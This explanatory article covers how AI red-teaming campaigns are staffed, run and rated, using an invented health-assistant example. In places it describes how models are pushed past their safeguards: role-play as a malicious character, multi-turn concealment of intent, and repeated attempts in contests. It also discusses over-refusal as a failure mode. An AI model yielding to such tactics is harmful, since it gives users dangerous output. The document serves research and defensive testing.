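# Who does what in AI safety evaluation: probing, rating, documenting and escalating model behaviour

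## The four tasks and the people who do them

AI safety evaluation means testing AI systems for behaviour that could hurt someone. For a language model, it consists of four tasks: trying to make the model misbehave (probing), judging its output (rating), writing down what went wrong so that others can check it (documenting), and taking serious cases to someone with the authority to act (escalating). An evaluator is anyone who does at least one of these. Some evaluators do all four in a working day, while others do only one and may never learn what happened as a result.

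A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The user's input is the prompt, and the model's output is the response. In a longer conversation, the model also uses earlier prompts and responses, so a late response may depend on something the user mentioned near the start. A refusal is a response that declines the request. Developers train their models to refuse some requests and handle others with care, according to a policy, which is the developer's written rules on what the model should and should not do.

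Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) observed in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* that models they had built at the AI developer Anthropic could be harmless simply by being unhelpful. Over-refusal, meaning declining a legitimate request, is also a failure, and a test that counts only harmful answers will miss it.

Developers test models because nobody writes the answers in advance, so nobody can proofread them. Safety training makes harmful answers rarer but doesn't rule them out. Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks on models of several sizes and types, and even the models with the strongest safety measures gave harmful answers in many cases. Testing before release gives the developer a chance to fix such answers before users see them. Testing has to continue after release because users keep inventing new ways to get them. One practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming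 LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) took up the subject after seeing Reddit users share conversations in which ChatGPT had given detailed answers about robbery. Another had come across an online community whose anonymous members discussed how to "tame" a social chatbot.

### The chain

Red teaming means finding a model's weaknesses by trying to make it fail, and a red teamer writes the adversarial inputs. A campaign is one planned round of red teaming with a set scope, team and model version. The table shows how a campaign's output moves from the first prompt to the developer's decision.

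| Task | What comes in | What goes out | Who usually does it | Developer decision it feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | The scope, the model version and the policy rules under test | Complete conversations, ideally with a note of what the red teamer was attempting | Crowdworkers, contractors, domain experts, the developer's own red team, outside evaluators | Which risks to test further |
| Rating | The conversations and a rubric (scoring instructions that turn the policy into ratings) | A judgement on each conversation: did the model break the rule, and how badly? | Contractors and crowdworkers; domain experts where the content is technical | Whether the model is good enough to release; which examples to use in further training |
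| Documenting | The rated conversations and the test conditions | Findings: documented failures, each with the evidence and context needed to check it | The red team or the researcher who ran the campaign | What to fix, and in what order |
| Escalating | A finding and its severity (a graded judgement of how much harm it could cause) | A report to someone who can act, and that person's answer | The red team's lead or manager; a contact person at an outside organisation | Whether to delay the release, add a safeguard or accept the risk |

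Real campaigns often combine tasks that the table lists separately. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. Some gave participants only the role of writing prompts, while others had separate roles for prompting, judging and reporting. The task in the last row is the easiest to leave unassigned. An earlier survey, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), found no standard procedure for reporting results, and its questions for organisers include who will see the reports and who is in charge of the fix.

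The people who do these tasks come from six groups. Crowdworkers do small paid tasks through online platforms. The Anthropic study used 324 of them, nearly all from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and about 50 produced about 80% of the attacks. Contractors work for outside firms that a developer hires to attack a model or to label its output in bulk. In *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), an engineer at an e-commerce company described "a massive, third-party team" that did only compliance review.

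Domain experts bring knowledge that the other groups lack, in fields such as medicine, law or national security. In the six exercises that the 2024 survey examined, they also had fewer limits on time and computing power than crowds did, and sometimes had access to versions of the model without its safety measures. Crowds with limited time focused on risks where attacks succeeded easily, so harder risks could go untested.

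The developer's own red team is made up of employees. The red teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed at Chinese technology companies worked in teams of eight to about fifty people, and some were engineers who did red teaming on top of another job.

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its risk assessments. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding their work with them, amid doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". Many safety researchers objected that the programme fell far short of what the company had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Government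 institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, also run tests. Demand for outside evaluators may soon grow because California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in red teaming comes from Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*). During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers, using independent evaluators who played the attacker against classified systems to find weaknesses that needed repair.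 By the 1990s other organisations were hiring "tiger teams" of specialists to do much the same. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon set up formal red teams to challenge its own analysts' assumptions.

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term "red teaming". Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

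Majumdar and colleagues think red teaming lost part of its role when it moved from the military to AI. A military red team could question the plan itself before anyone acted on it, while AI red teams mostly attack a model that already exists. The criticism is fair, and it applies to the whole four-task chain. A campaign can show that a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice under pressure, but it is poorly suited to judging whether the company should have built the chatbot at all.

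### When an attack counts as a success

Computer security also had less need for a separate rating step. A tester who tries to read a protected file either gets the contents or doesn't, so the result is usually clear. But a language model responds to every prompt, so someone has to decide whether the response is bad enough to count as a failure.

Ganguli and colleagues measured how hard this decision is. Each crowdworker talked with a model and then scored, from 0 to 4, how successfully they had made it "say something bad". Three other people then read each of 1,000 of these conversations and scored them on the same scale. Agreement among all four people, measured by Fleiss's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would produce), was 0.32. Reducing the scale to yes or no raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker's own score raised it to at most 0.55. Attackers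 therefore saw their work somewhat differently from the readers, but most of the disagreement was among the readers. The low figures probably reflect both the difficulty of the material and the researchers' deliberate choice to leave "harmful" undefined.

The practitioners in the 2026 interviews describe where such disagreements come from. Two were unsure whether a model that prints the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song has violated copyright. One, doing research abroad, did not know how to treat prompts about smoking cannabis because the law there differed from the law at home. Some responses open with a refusal and then give the harmful content anyway. Others look alarming but are useless, such as bomb-making instructions that are pure fiction. Those instructions could count as a successful attack because the model complied with the request, or as a failed one because nobody could build anything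 from them. Both readings are defensible, but a campaign's success rate can't be interpreted unless the campaign chooses one.

### One person or several

Judging whether an answer is really dangerous often takes knowledge that a good attacker does not have. Ganguli and colleagues could not tell whether their crowdworkers knew enough chemistry to assess an answer about making methamphetamine. An interviewee of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues said that only a professional can tell whether instructions about poison gas are accurate. Some crowdworkers in the Anthropic study were much better at attacking than others, but there is no particular reason to expect the best attackers to be the most careful judges, which is an argument for letting people specialise.

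Independence also matters. A red teamer who scores their own attempts has some reason, if only pride, to count them as successes. Managers can push for the opposite result. A red teamer at an outsourcing firm told Ren and colleagues that on the fifth day of testing his boss hinted that they should let the blue team (the defenders) win to avoid trouble later. Closeness to the developers can also narrow the probing. Another interviewee said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model look for faults along the same lines and become less creative.

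Sometimes there are also too many conversations for red teamers to rate themselves. One practitioner in the 2026 interviews had run a competition that produced more than two million chats, too many for any team of red teamers to read, so machines did most of the rating.

But dividing the work means that context is lost at each handover. A red teamer knows what they were trying to do, which approaches failed first and which detail in the conversation made the attack succeed. The rater gets a transcript, the manager gets a summary, and the engineer who has to fix the problem may get one line. Combining the roles avoids this. One safety researcher whom Ren and colleagues interviewed follows new threats, designs the tests, runs the attacks, analyses the results, writes the report and takes it to the departments concerned. Splitting the work too finely can also leave nobody looking at the whole.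 At a social media company in the same study, four colleagues each watched for an assigned set of keywords, and their discussions did not go beyond the list.

Reusing someone else's test material is also a handover, though the original author is absent. Ten of the 22 practitioners in the 2026 study worked with existing datasets, and they usually adopted the datasets' definitions of harm. One, however, removed 100 copyright prompts from a widely used dataset because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them.

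Some of the lost context is easy to keep. Ganguli and colleagues had each crowdworker write a short description of the planned attack before starting. Giving the rater this description reduces guesswork, but it also tells them what to expect, which makes their rating a little less independent. The evidence so far makes a fairly strong case for having someone other than the attacker do the rating, but the case for splitting the work further is weaker and depends mostly on volume.

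Everyday practice is much less orderly than the table. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people in eight countries who create or reuse datasets for red teaming. All had a background in computer science, fifteen were PhD students, and only three came from industry. Twenty saw red teaming as a search through the space of possible prompts for many varied attacks that work. The other two saw it as detecting bad content. Nineteen tested only single exchanges, but one participant who studied longer conversations had found that a request the model rejects outright can succeed over several turns if the user conceals its purpose.

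Rating got much less attention. Only eight practitioners had people check the outputs at all, and most described no criteria for choosing those people. None had worked with an expert from outside computer science on red teaming, though several thought such experts were needed. These practitioners typically publish a dataset or a paper, which may not reach anyone able to change the model. The study describes the people who build many of the public tests that others reuse, but it provides little evidence about how large developers run their campaigns, because companies have more staff and direct contact with the engineers.

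### A health assistant and one rule

The following case and its figures are invented. A developer is preparing to release a health assistant, a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms and medicines. The campaign tests one of the many rules in its policy: the assistant must not give a medication dose that would be unsafe for the person described in the conversation. Red teamers will hold 400 conversations with the assistant, trying in each to make it break that rule. Two raters, neither of whom wrote the prompts, will read every conversation in full and decide separately whether the assistant broke the rule, making 800 judgements in total. The red team's lead will write up the failures and take the worst of them to the person who can hold back the release.

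Applying even a single rule takes judgement. If the assistant names a dose that suits most adults to a user who mentioned kidney disease six messages earlier, a red teamer without medical training might conclude that the attempt to elicit a breach had failed, while a pharmacist might well call the answer a breach. A rater who received only the last exchange could not tell. An assistant that refused to discuss doses at all would pass all 400 conversations, but it would not help someone who wants to know how often they can take an ordinary painkiller. The rule does not cover that failure, so the campaign will not detect it unless its planners add a test for it.

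## Choosing the scope, the model version and the people

Before a campaign starts, its planners choose which harm to look for, which version of the model to attack, whom to hire and on what terms. These choices largely determine what the campaign can find. Careful rating can't make up for a poor choice, because raters only see the conversations that the red teamers had.

### What harm, to whom, caused by whom

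A threat model describes who could come to harm through a system, in what way, and who or what would cause it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) advises planners to start each area of testing by asking "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" At OpenAI, employees usually set the first priorities because they have seen the early test results and expect certain abilities to have improved. Outside experts then narrow or widen the list. For GPT-4, the company prioritised natural science, cybersecurity and signs of autonomous or power-seeking behaviour. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, it focused more on misleading pictures and bias.

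In the invented health assistant case, the harm is an overdose or another unsafe dose, and the person harmed is the user or someone the user looks after. The cause could be a poisoner who asks the assistant for help, but it is more likely to be a tired parent who forgets to mention a child's weight, or a patient in pain who keeps asking whether a little more would really hurt. Neither the parent nor the patient is an attacker in the computer security sense, so red teamers who only play attackers would miss both. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, recommends testing ordinary use as well as deliberate attacks.

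Many testers have only a vague idea of whom they are protecting. When Ren and colleagues asked practitioners in China, one named gullible people, another named teenagers, and a third named only the customers of the company's own shopping platform. Few used research on real users. Most of the testing took place after the product was finished and shortly before its release, too late for the findings to change the design much.

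Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, start one step earlier, with the decision that the test should inform. Their worked example is an official deciding whether to allow an AI system to be deployed. The official fears that software developers with no security training could use it to attack critical infrastructure, but is responsible for only one state and concerned only with the coming year. If that state has no nuclear plants, evaluators don't need to write a scenario about attacking one.

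Suppose also that the official worries only about developers who already work at the infrastructure companies. These insiders can program and know their employer's systems, so an AI system that helps with either adds little danger. They lack the skill to move from one computer to others inside the network while running malicious code, so that is the ability to test. The last step is to set a threshold, the level at which the ability becomes dangerous. Here it could be moving through the network in a way that standard security products would probably miss.

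Gekker and colleagues advise experts to agree on the threshold while they design the test, so that they don't have to argue about it once the results are in. This is practitioners' advice, without experimental evidence that campaigns planned this way work better. It still seems right, if only because a team that sees a bad result a week before launch has a strong incentive to decide that the threshold was too strict.

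The person who can delay the health assistant's release agrees in advance to do so if testing turns up even one confirmed answer that could put someone in hospital. Red teaming suits this rule because a single good example is enough to apply it. It would be poorly suited to a rule such as "fewer than 1% of conversations may fail", because red teamers choose unusually difficult conversations, so their failure rate can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users will get a bad answer.

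Some threat models also need a baseline. When the concern is that a model gives out dangerous information, the Frontier Model Forum suggests measuring how much the model adds to what a web search already provides. For other harms, such as bias, it may matter more whether the system shows the fault at all. Unsafe dosing advice belongs in this second group, because a patient who follows it is no better off if a website gives the same advice.

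Planners then decide which of the developer's policy rules to test. A narrow scope gives red teamers a clear target and raters a clear question, while an open one can reveal failures that no rule anticipates. OpenAI's testers found, for instance, that the speech version of GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice when answering. Staff then have to decide whether an existing rule covers such a finding and, if none does, whether to write one.

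Open instructions also leave gaps. Ganguli and colleagues let their crowdworkers pick their own topics and saw no attacks aimed at the models' ability to write code, although the models were trained partly on code. The health campaign instead tests only the dose rule. To catch over-refusal, its planners add 50 ordinary questions about doses, separate from the 400 conversations. All the figures for this campaign are invented.

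### Which version of the model

A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits harmful output. Some safeguards are part of the model, such as training to refuse certain requests, and others surround it, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers or a team that closes the accounts of people who misuse the product. Developers add safeguards in stages, so the same prompt can produce a harmful answer in March and a refusal in May. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four levels of access, and the table shows what testers can conclude at each.

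| Version under test | What a harmful answer shows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, with no safeguards | The underlying model can produce this content | Whether any user could get it from the finished product. A weak answer proves little, because models at this stage are hard to use and don't show everything they will be able to do after further training |
| Before release, with some safeguards | The model's training to refuse has a gap | Whether a filter outside the model would have caught the answer |
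| Before release, with safeguards in the model and around it | Users could probably get this answer on launch day | Whether monitoring and account bans, which may not be running yet, would stop repeated attempts |
| After release | Users can get this answer now | Whether any of them already have |

Testing an early version gives the developer the most time to act, but the results go out of date fastest. Tests of a model without safeguards may find a fault that later training removes, or miss an ability that later training brings out. Testing the released product gives the most realistic picture, but it makes the public the first testers.

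At every level of testing, a clean result is harder to interpret than a failure. If none of 400 attacks on the finished product succeeds, the planners don't know whether the model refused or a filter blocked them. The difference matters if the developer later sells the same model to another company without the filter. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends testing the model as well as the full system around it. A developer's own staff can usually arrange access to the model without its filters, but outside organisations have to negotiate for it.

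The way testers reach the model also affects what they find. A programming interface lets them send prompts in bulk. The consumer product shows what users will see. A purpose-built platform can display several answers to the same prompt side by side, which makes it easier to catch a fault that appears only some of the time.

For the health assistant, the planners choose the version the company intends to release, with its safeguards switched on. The red teamers reach it through the same app patients will use. The engineers promise not to change the assistant until the last conversation is over. If they updated it after 200 conversations, the red teamers would end up testing two different assistants, each half as thoroughly as planned.

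### Who should do the testing

Generalists, meaning people with no special training in the subject, are the easiest testers to find in large numbers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 2,000 volunteers, some of them children, took part in the 2023 exercise at DEF CON. Generalists write like ordinary users, so they are good at finding the failures ordinary users will run into. They can judge whether an answer is insulting or openly discriminatory, but they usually can't judge whether a drug dose is safe.

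Domain experts can judge that, and they also know where to look. A nurse knows which medicines people commonly confuse, and a biologist knows which step of an experiment is difficult. Scientists helped OpenAI assess how well its o1 models could write protocols for biological experiments. But expertise in one field can also narrow a campaign. Developers have begun using mental health professionals to test for psychological harm. Lutz and Weyl (2026), in *Red teaming with faith leaders*, object that most of the world's people turn to other support in a crisis, often a religious leader. A psychologist may therefore not recognise the conversations in which those users need help. Experts also have their own interests. Ahmad and colleagues warn that early access to a model can give testers an unfair advantage in their research or business.

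Members of a group that a harm would affect often know things that are hard to learn any other way. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 South Koreans who study at or graduated from universities outside the Seoul area. Employers and acquaintances often treat these students and graduates as less able. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express that prejudice. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in competitive neighbourhoods want only tutors from famous universities, so he had the chatbot play such a parent gossiping after an interview.

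Together the participants made 82 attempts and counted 52 as successes. The study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show that outsiders would have found less, though probably few of them would have thought of the tutor's scenario. Members of a group may also judge the same conversation more severely than outsiders do, which matters when planners choose raters.

A developer's own staff know the model best and can test versions that the company can't show to anyone else. They are useful early on for working out where outside testers should concentrate. However, Gillespie and colleagues point out that many of these staff have no training in law, history or the languages and cultures of the people who will use the product. Employees may also find it hard to refuse a red-teaming assignment or raise a concern in public.

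Campaigns need more expertise as models improve. A tester can catch a chatbot writing nonsense about medicines by checking the leaflet from the packet. A better chatbot that is right nearly every time may still make mistakes about how two drugs interact in a patient with a third condition, and it will state them as confidently as its correct answers. For this reason, Ahmad and colleagues expect testers to need increasing knowledge. They also expect harmful answers to take more effort to obtain as safeguards improve. According to *Locating Risk* (2025), automating routine labelling leaves people with the more complex and sensitive material, including hate speech and simulated harmful behaviour.

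The health campaign uses ten red teamers, who each hold 40 conversations. Six are generalists, two are nurses, and two have kidney disease and take several medicines every day. Company staff try out the assistant for a day beforehand and write the instructions. Both raters are pharmacists. This mix is weak on children's medicines, and a planner who worried most about parents would hire a paediatric nurse instead of a sixth generalist.

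### Pay and protection

Working conditions affect both the people who work on a campaign and its results. Paying workers per conversation, for example, rewards them for repeating an easy attack with small changes. A contractor who fears losing the job may keep working with harmful material long after they should have stopped.

Ganguli and colleagues described their pay arrangements in unusual detail in 2022. Anthropic paid workers on Mechanical Turk between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Workers could finish at least two sets an hour, so they could earn at least $15 an hour, California's minimum wage at the time. On Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, Anthropic paid $20 an hour. Specialists in online safety had advised the researchers to pay for time because quotas add stress, but they managed this only for the people who reviewed finished conversations.

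The protections were fairly extensive, though counselling is not listed among them. The instructions warned workers specifically about the content, told them to choose topics within their own tolerance for risk, and suggested breaks and time limits. Reviewers, who had to read conversations other people had chosen, could preview each one and skip it. They also shared a chat channel with the researchers.

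Other workers at the time had much worse terms. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reported on outsourced workers in Kenya whose job was to make ChatGPT less toxic.

Advertised pay has since become much higher for some people. On December 4, 2026, median rates for law, medicine and finance work open to US residents ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which a job board compiles from public advertisements. These figures cover AI training work in general, without a separate figure for red teaming, and advertised rates don't show how many hours a worker will get. The people competing for the work include professionals facing layoffs and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

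Higher pay has not made the work secure. 凤凰网's 2026 feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") follows a former journalist, whom it calls Katya. She joined a project at Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers, and wrote questions, ideal answers and the criteria for judging them. She liked the work and the pay, but nobody told her whose AI the project was for or what its purpose was. The project stopped two days after she started, and some days later a supervisor announced that it was over. Mercor then offered her a job rating conversations between a chatbot and real users, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after she signed.

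One person's experience can't show how common this is, but *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union on data workers in the United States, describes similar complaints about low wages, unpaid training time, unclear standards for judging their work, and no mental health protection. This should also worry planners because a rater who doesn't know what a product is for can't easily tell whether a borderline answer matters. For example, a sentence about painkillers may be harmless in a tool for pharmacists but dangerous in an app for teenagers.

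Rules about AI tools also belong in the instructions. Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) that several of the thousands of contractors who help improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

Confidentiality agreements partly protect the public, because a working attack can help criminals and real conversations contain private matters. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) described people who read ChatGPT users' prompts, some containing sensitive personal information, to improve the models. But these agreements can also stop workers from describing their working conditions, and they hide much of red teaming from researchers, as *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) noted. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the agreements may not cover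 a worker's feelings about the job, so red teamers from different companies could still support one another. A planner can remove the doubt by writing that exception into the contract.

### How harmful is the work?

The most reassuring evidence comes from Anthropic's own survey. Reviewers rated ten feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The average was 0.31 for upset and 0.24 each for ashamed, nervous and afraid, against 1.73 for attentive. Some added that the tasks were fun. But the averages come from only 49 responses by 15 people, all of whom had read conversations that others produced. The survey was optional, and people who hated the work could have left. It shows that a small group of willing reviewers with decent pay, a skip button and friendly contact with the researchers felt little distress soon afterwards. Ganguli and colleagues report that the people who wrote the attacks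 also enjoyed the work, but they publish no comparable figures for them.

The most alarming evidence comes from content moderators, who remove harmful posts from social media. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of 188 moderators in which 93.1% had moderate to severe distress. The comparison with red teaming is limited because moderators may have to look at thousands of violent or sexual images and videos in a day, whereas a red teamer working with a chatbot mostly reads text.

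Even for moderators, it is uncertain whether the work causes harm. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) compared American moderators with people in technical support and data labelling, but nobody had assessed any of them before they took the job. It concludes only that the work may put some people at higher risk. Most of the research also concerns full-time moderators, and *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) points out that much less is known about crowdworkers.

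Pendse and colleagues argue that red teaming could be worse than moderation in one respect. A moderator sees what someone else has made, while a red teamer has to imagine a harmful person, write that person's part and then examine the result. They support this with research on other activities. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a learner they knew was simulated. The signs were weaker but still present when the learner communicated only by text. Actors who play disturbed characters sometimes have trouble leaving the role behind. These findings make harm to red teamers plausible, but none of this research was on red teamers.

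There is little direct evidence of how red teaming affects the people who do it. For *AURA* (2024), Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people who work with harmful content and interviewed 22, but only nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees did any red teaming. Pendse and colleagues draw on this research for reports of poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and moral injury (distress after acting against one's own moral beliefs). Interviews like these can show that some red teamers suffer, but not how many.

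Kim and colleagues come closest to a measurement, because they tested the same 20 people before and after red teaming. Distress rose by an average of about 1.1 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, a large effect. Participants also came to think that others valued their group less, though their own self-esteem stayed about the same. Five had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart or a feeling of shame, but 14 said that 45 minutes was too short. Some felt that they were protecting people like themselves.

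The study had no control group doing another tiring task, and the second measurement came straight after the session, so it can't establish lasting harm. It may understate the immediate effect, because the researchers screened out seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. On the other hand, the participants were provoking insults against themselves, which most red teamers never have to do.

The evidence supports protecting everyone and watching closely for the few who do badly. It doesn't show that most red teamers are traumatised, and a favourable survey doesn't show that the work is safe. Unused counselling isn't good evidence of safety either. Organisers at DEF CON had therapists on call and were reassured when nobody used them, but Gillespie and colleagues reply that people may stay away because of stigma, strict targets or fear for their jobs. They also warn that an employer who monitors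 its workers' moods can easily end up spying on them, so it is probably better to have a counsellor who reports to nobody in the company.

Pendse and colleagues suggest some inexpensive protections: a varied workload, a separate computer profile for playing harmful characters, and a conversation afterwards about how it felt as well as what worked. They also note that most moderators never see what their work achieves, which can make it feel pointless. Red teamers under strict confidentiality may be in the same position.

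The health campaign therefore pays its red teamers by the hour and allows 15 minutes for each conversation, which comes to ten hours per person. Anyone can abandon a conversation without giving a reason or losing pay, and an outside counsellor is available to the whole team, including the two pharmacists. The campaign specifically warns the two testers with kidney disease that they may have to read confident advice that would injure someone with their condition. Once the developer has decided what to do, each red teamer will receive a short message about which of their findings led to a change.

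## Probing: writing inputs meant to make the model fail

A red teamer starts with an instruction, which may leave nearly everything open or specify the rule to break and the kind of user to imitate. The red teamer plans an approach, talks to the model, tries something else when it refuses, decides when to stop, and scores the attempt. The organisers' decisions about each step change what the campaign finds.

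### A session from instruction to self-rating

In Anthropic's 2022 experiment, Ganguli and colleagues gave crowdworkers a loose instruction to "make the AI behave badly" and a short list of example topics. They advised the workers to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep each conversation to one topic. The workers wrote down their plan before they started talking to the model.

After every message, the worker saw two responses from the model and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a separate model that scores harmfulness. A language model's output is partly random, so a second response gives the worker a second chance to get a harmful one. If a model answers some prompt harmfully one time in ten, at least one of two responses will be harmful 19% of the time. Ordinary users usually see only one response, so this design probably makes attacks look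 more successful than they would be in normal use.

Organisers differ on when a conversation should end. Ganguli and colleagues asked for four turns (a turn is one message and the reply to it) but didn't enforce the number, and most conversations had between one and four. Slack, Wang and colleagues, in *A Holistic Approach for Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, set a maximum of five and told red teamers they could stop once they had succeeded. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, encouraged 10 to 15 turns and let red teamers decide when to stop. The conversations in that study averaged 16.4 turns.

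A red teamer who stops at the first success saves time and avoids further unpleasant reading, but nobody learns how much worse the answers could get. A health assistant that has suggested one tablet too many might suggest five too many if the user keeps complaining of pain.

At the end of each conversation, Anthropic's workers rated their own attack on a five-point scale from 0 to 4. Most ratings were near 0 or 4, with more at 0 than at 4, and workers reported success in about 35% of attacks. They did the conversations in sets of five, usually changing the topic each time.

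### What 38,961 attacks found and missed

The 35% is an average over twelve models, in three sizes and with four levels of protection. Nearly half of the attacks (17,739) targeted a single large model whose only safety measure was a set of example conversations showing good behaviour, because the researchers needed extra attacks on that model as training data. Readers can therefore infer little from the average about any one model from 2022, and nothing about models on sale now.

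Comparisons between the models are more useful, because Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers at random and didn't tell them which model they were attacking. Among models trained on people's judgements of helpful and harmless answers, the larger ones were harder to attack, at least according to the automatic harmfulness scores, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

About 50 workers wrote most of the attacks, and some of the attacks were nearly identical. Ganguli and colleagues noticed workers reusing a fill-in-the-blank request for an insult, changing only the target and the first letter of the insulting word. A worker could produce dozens of these without considering whether they were useful. The researchers blamed the payment per set of conversations, which rewarded speed. They didn't test another pay scheme, so their evidence is circumstantial, but it is hard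 to think of a better explanation. Weidinger and colleagues later paid for time so that nobody had a reason to rush.

The released dataset of nearly 39,000 attempts also had a large gap, with no role-play attacks. A few Anthropic employees, trying out the models informally, found that they could get harmful answers by asking a model to play a malicious character. This worked even on a model with some of the strongest safety training in the study.

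### Reading a success rate

Contests give attackers a different incentive by paying for results. In a public contest that the red-teaming company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, competitors broke every model many times. The most robust one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode switched on, failed in 1.47% of chats. If every attempt independently had that same chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

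Some developers now test models against repeated attempts to get unsafe help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one set of tests in which automated attackers get a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.) The health campaign similarly needs to distinguish a patient who asks once from one who asks every evening for a month, because they face different risks from the same assistant.

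A stored set of attacks can also bias comparisons between models. If red teamers wrote the prompts by trial and error against one model, the set contains prompts that made that model fail, which may make other models look better by comparison. OpenAI acknowledges this bias in its own fixed set, which it built by attacking older models. As expected, those models refuse less often on it. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, tried to avoid the bias in one of its datasets. Its red teamers wrote 91.5% of the prompts without targeting any specific model, and someone who had seen no model responses chose which prompts to keep.

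### Instructions assembled from parts

Weidinger and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, wanted more control over what people attacked. Their software assembled a new instruction for each conversation from up to five parameters:

- the rule that the red teamer should try to make the model break
- how adversarial to be: low, medium or high
- the use to imitate, such as looking for information or entertainment
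- a topic, which the red teamer chose before starting
- for rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target.

One instruction, for example, named a rule against helping people obtain things that cause immediate physical harm. The red teamer had to pretend to be learning about a subject, and could beg, threaten or use tricks. An instruction with low adversariality would produce a conversation more like an ordinary user's. In January 2024, 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations this way, spending about 12 minutes on each.

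The software chose most of the values at random, so the researchers could later compare the model's failures across combinations. In an exploratory analysis, the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of non-white women than about white men. It showed no significant difference by race alone or by gender alone, so a campaign that tested the two separately could have missed the problem.

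Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether members of a targeted group succeed more often than outsiders, which the South Korean study couldn't show. They assigned half of the attacks on each demographic group to its members and half to outsiders. Members made the model break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts and outsiders in 29%, a difference that could be due to chance. Members may still find different failures, even if they don't find more.

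The evidence that these instructions improve coverage is weaker. The researchers took up to 4,000 conversations each from STAR, the Anthropic dataset, the 2023 exercise at DEF CON and a collection of real conversations in which users had flagged a chatbot's behaviour. They used software to group the conversations by content into 20 clusters. STAR's largest clusters concerned gender bias, racism and medical matters, as its instructions intended. The largest clusters in the Anthropic dataset concerned help with malicious acts, sexual or other creative writing, and crime, although its organisers had asked for nothing so specific.

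So the instructions did steer people. But Weidinger and colleagues claim "improved coverage" in their abstract, while beside the map they describe STAR's coverage as similar to the other datasets'. The cluster counts support the more modest description. The three largest clusters held 56% of the STAR conversations, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. The comparison also wasn't a controlled experiment, because different people had attacked different models in different years, and writing style can also affect where conversations fall on the map.

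About 30% of the flagged conversations fell in a cluster of requests for advice and recommendations, compared with only about 1% of STAR's conversations and an even smaller share of the other two datasets. Some users may have flagged answers in this cluster that were useless rather than harmful, but red teamers in all three efforts had still spent very little time on one of the most common things people ask chatbots to do.

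For the health assistant, the planners combine five kinds of user, including the parent of a small child and someone with kidney disease, with four kinds of medicine. This gives 20 combinations, with 20 conversations each. The instruction also sets how hard the red teamer should push. All the figures for this campaign are invented. If the assistant fails in one conversation in ten for some combination, there is about a 12% chance that all 20 attempts will miss it. Dividing the same 400 conversations among four levels of patient age as well would leave five for each combination, which is why Weidinger and colleagues warn that the number of conversations has to grow with the number of combinations being compared.

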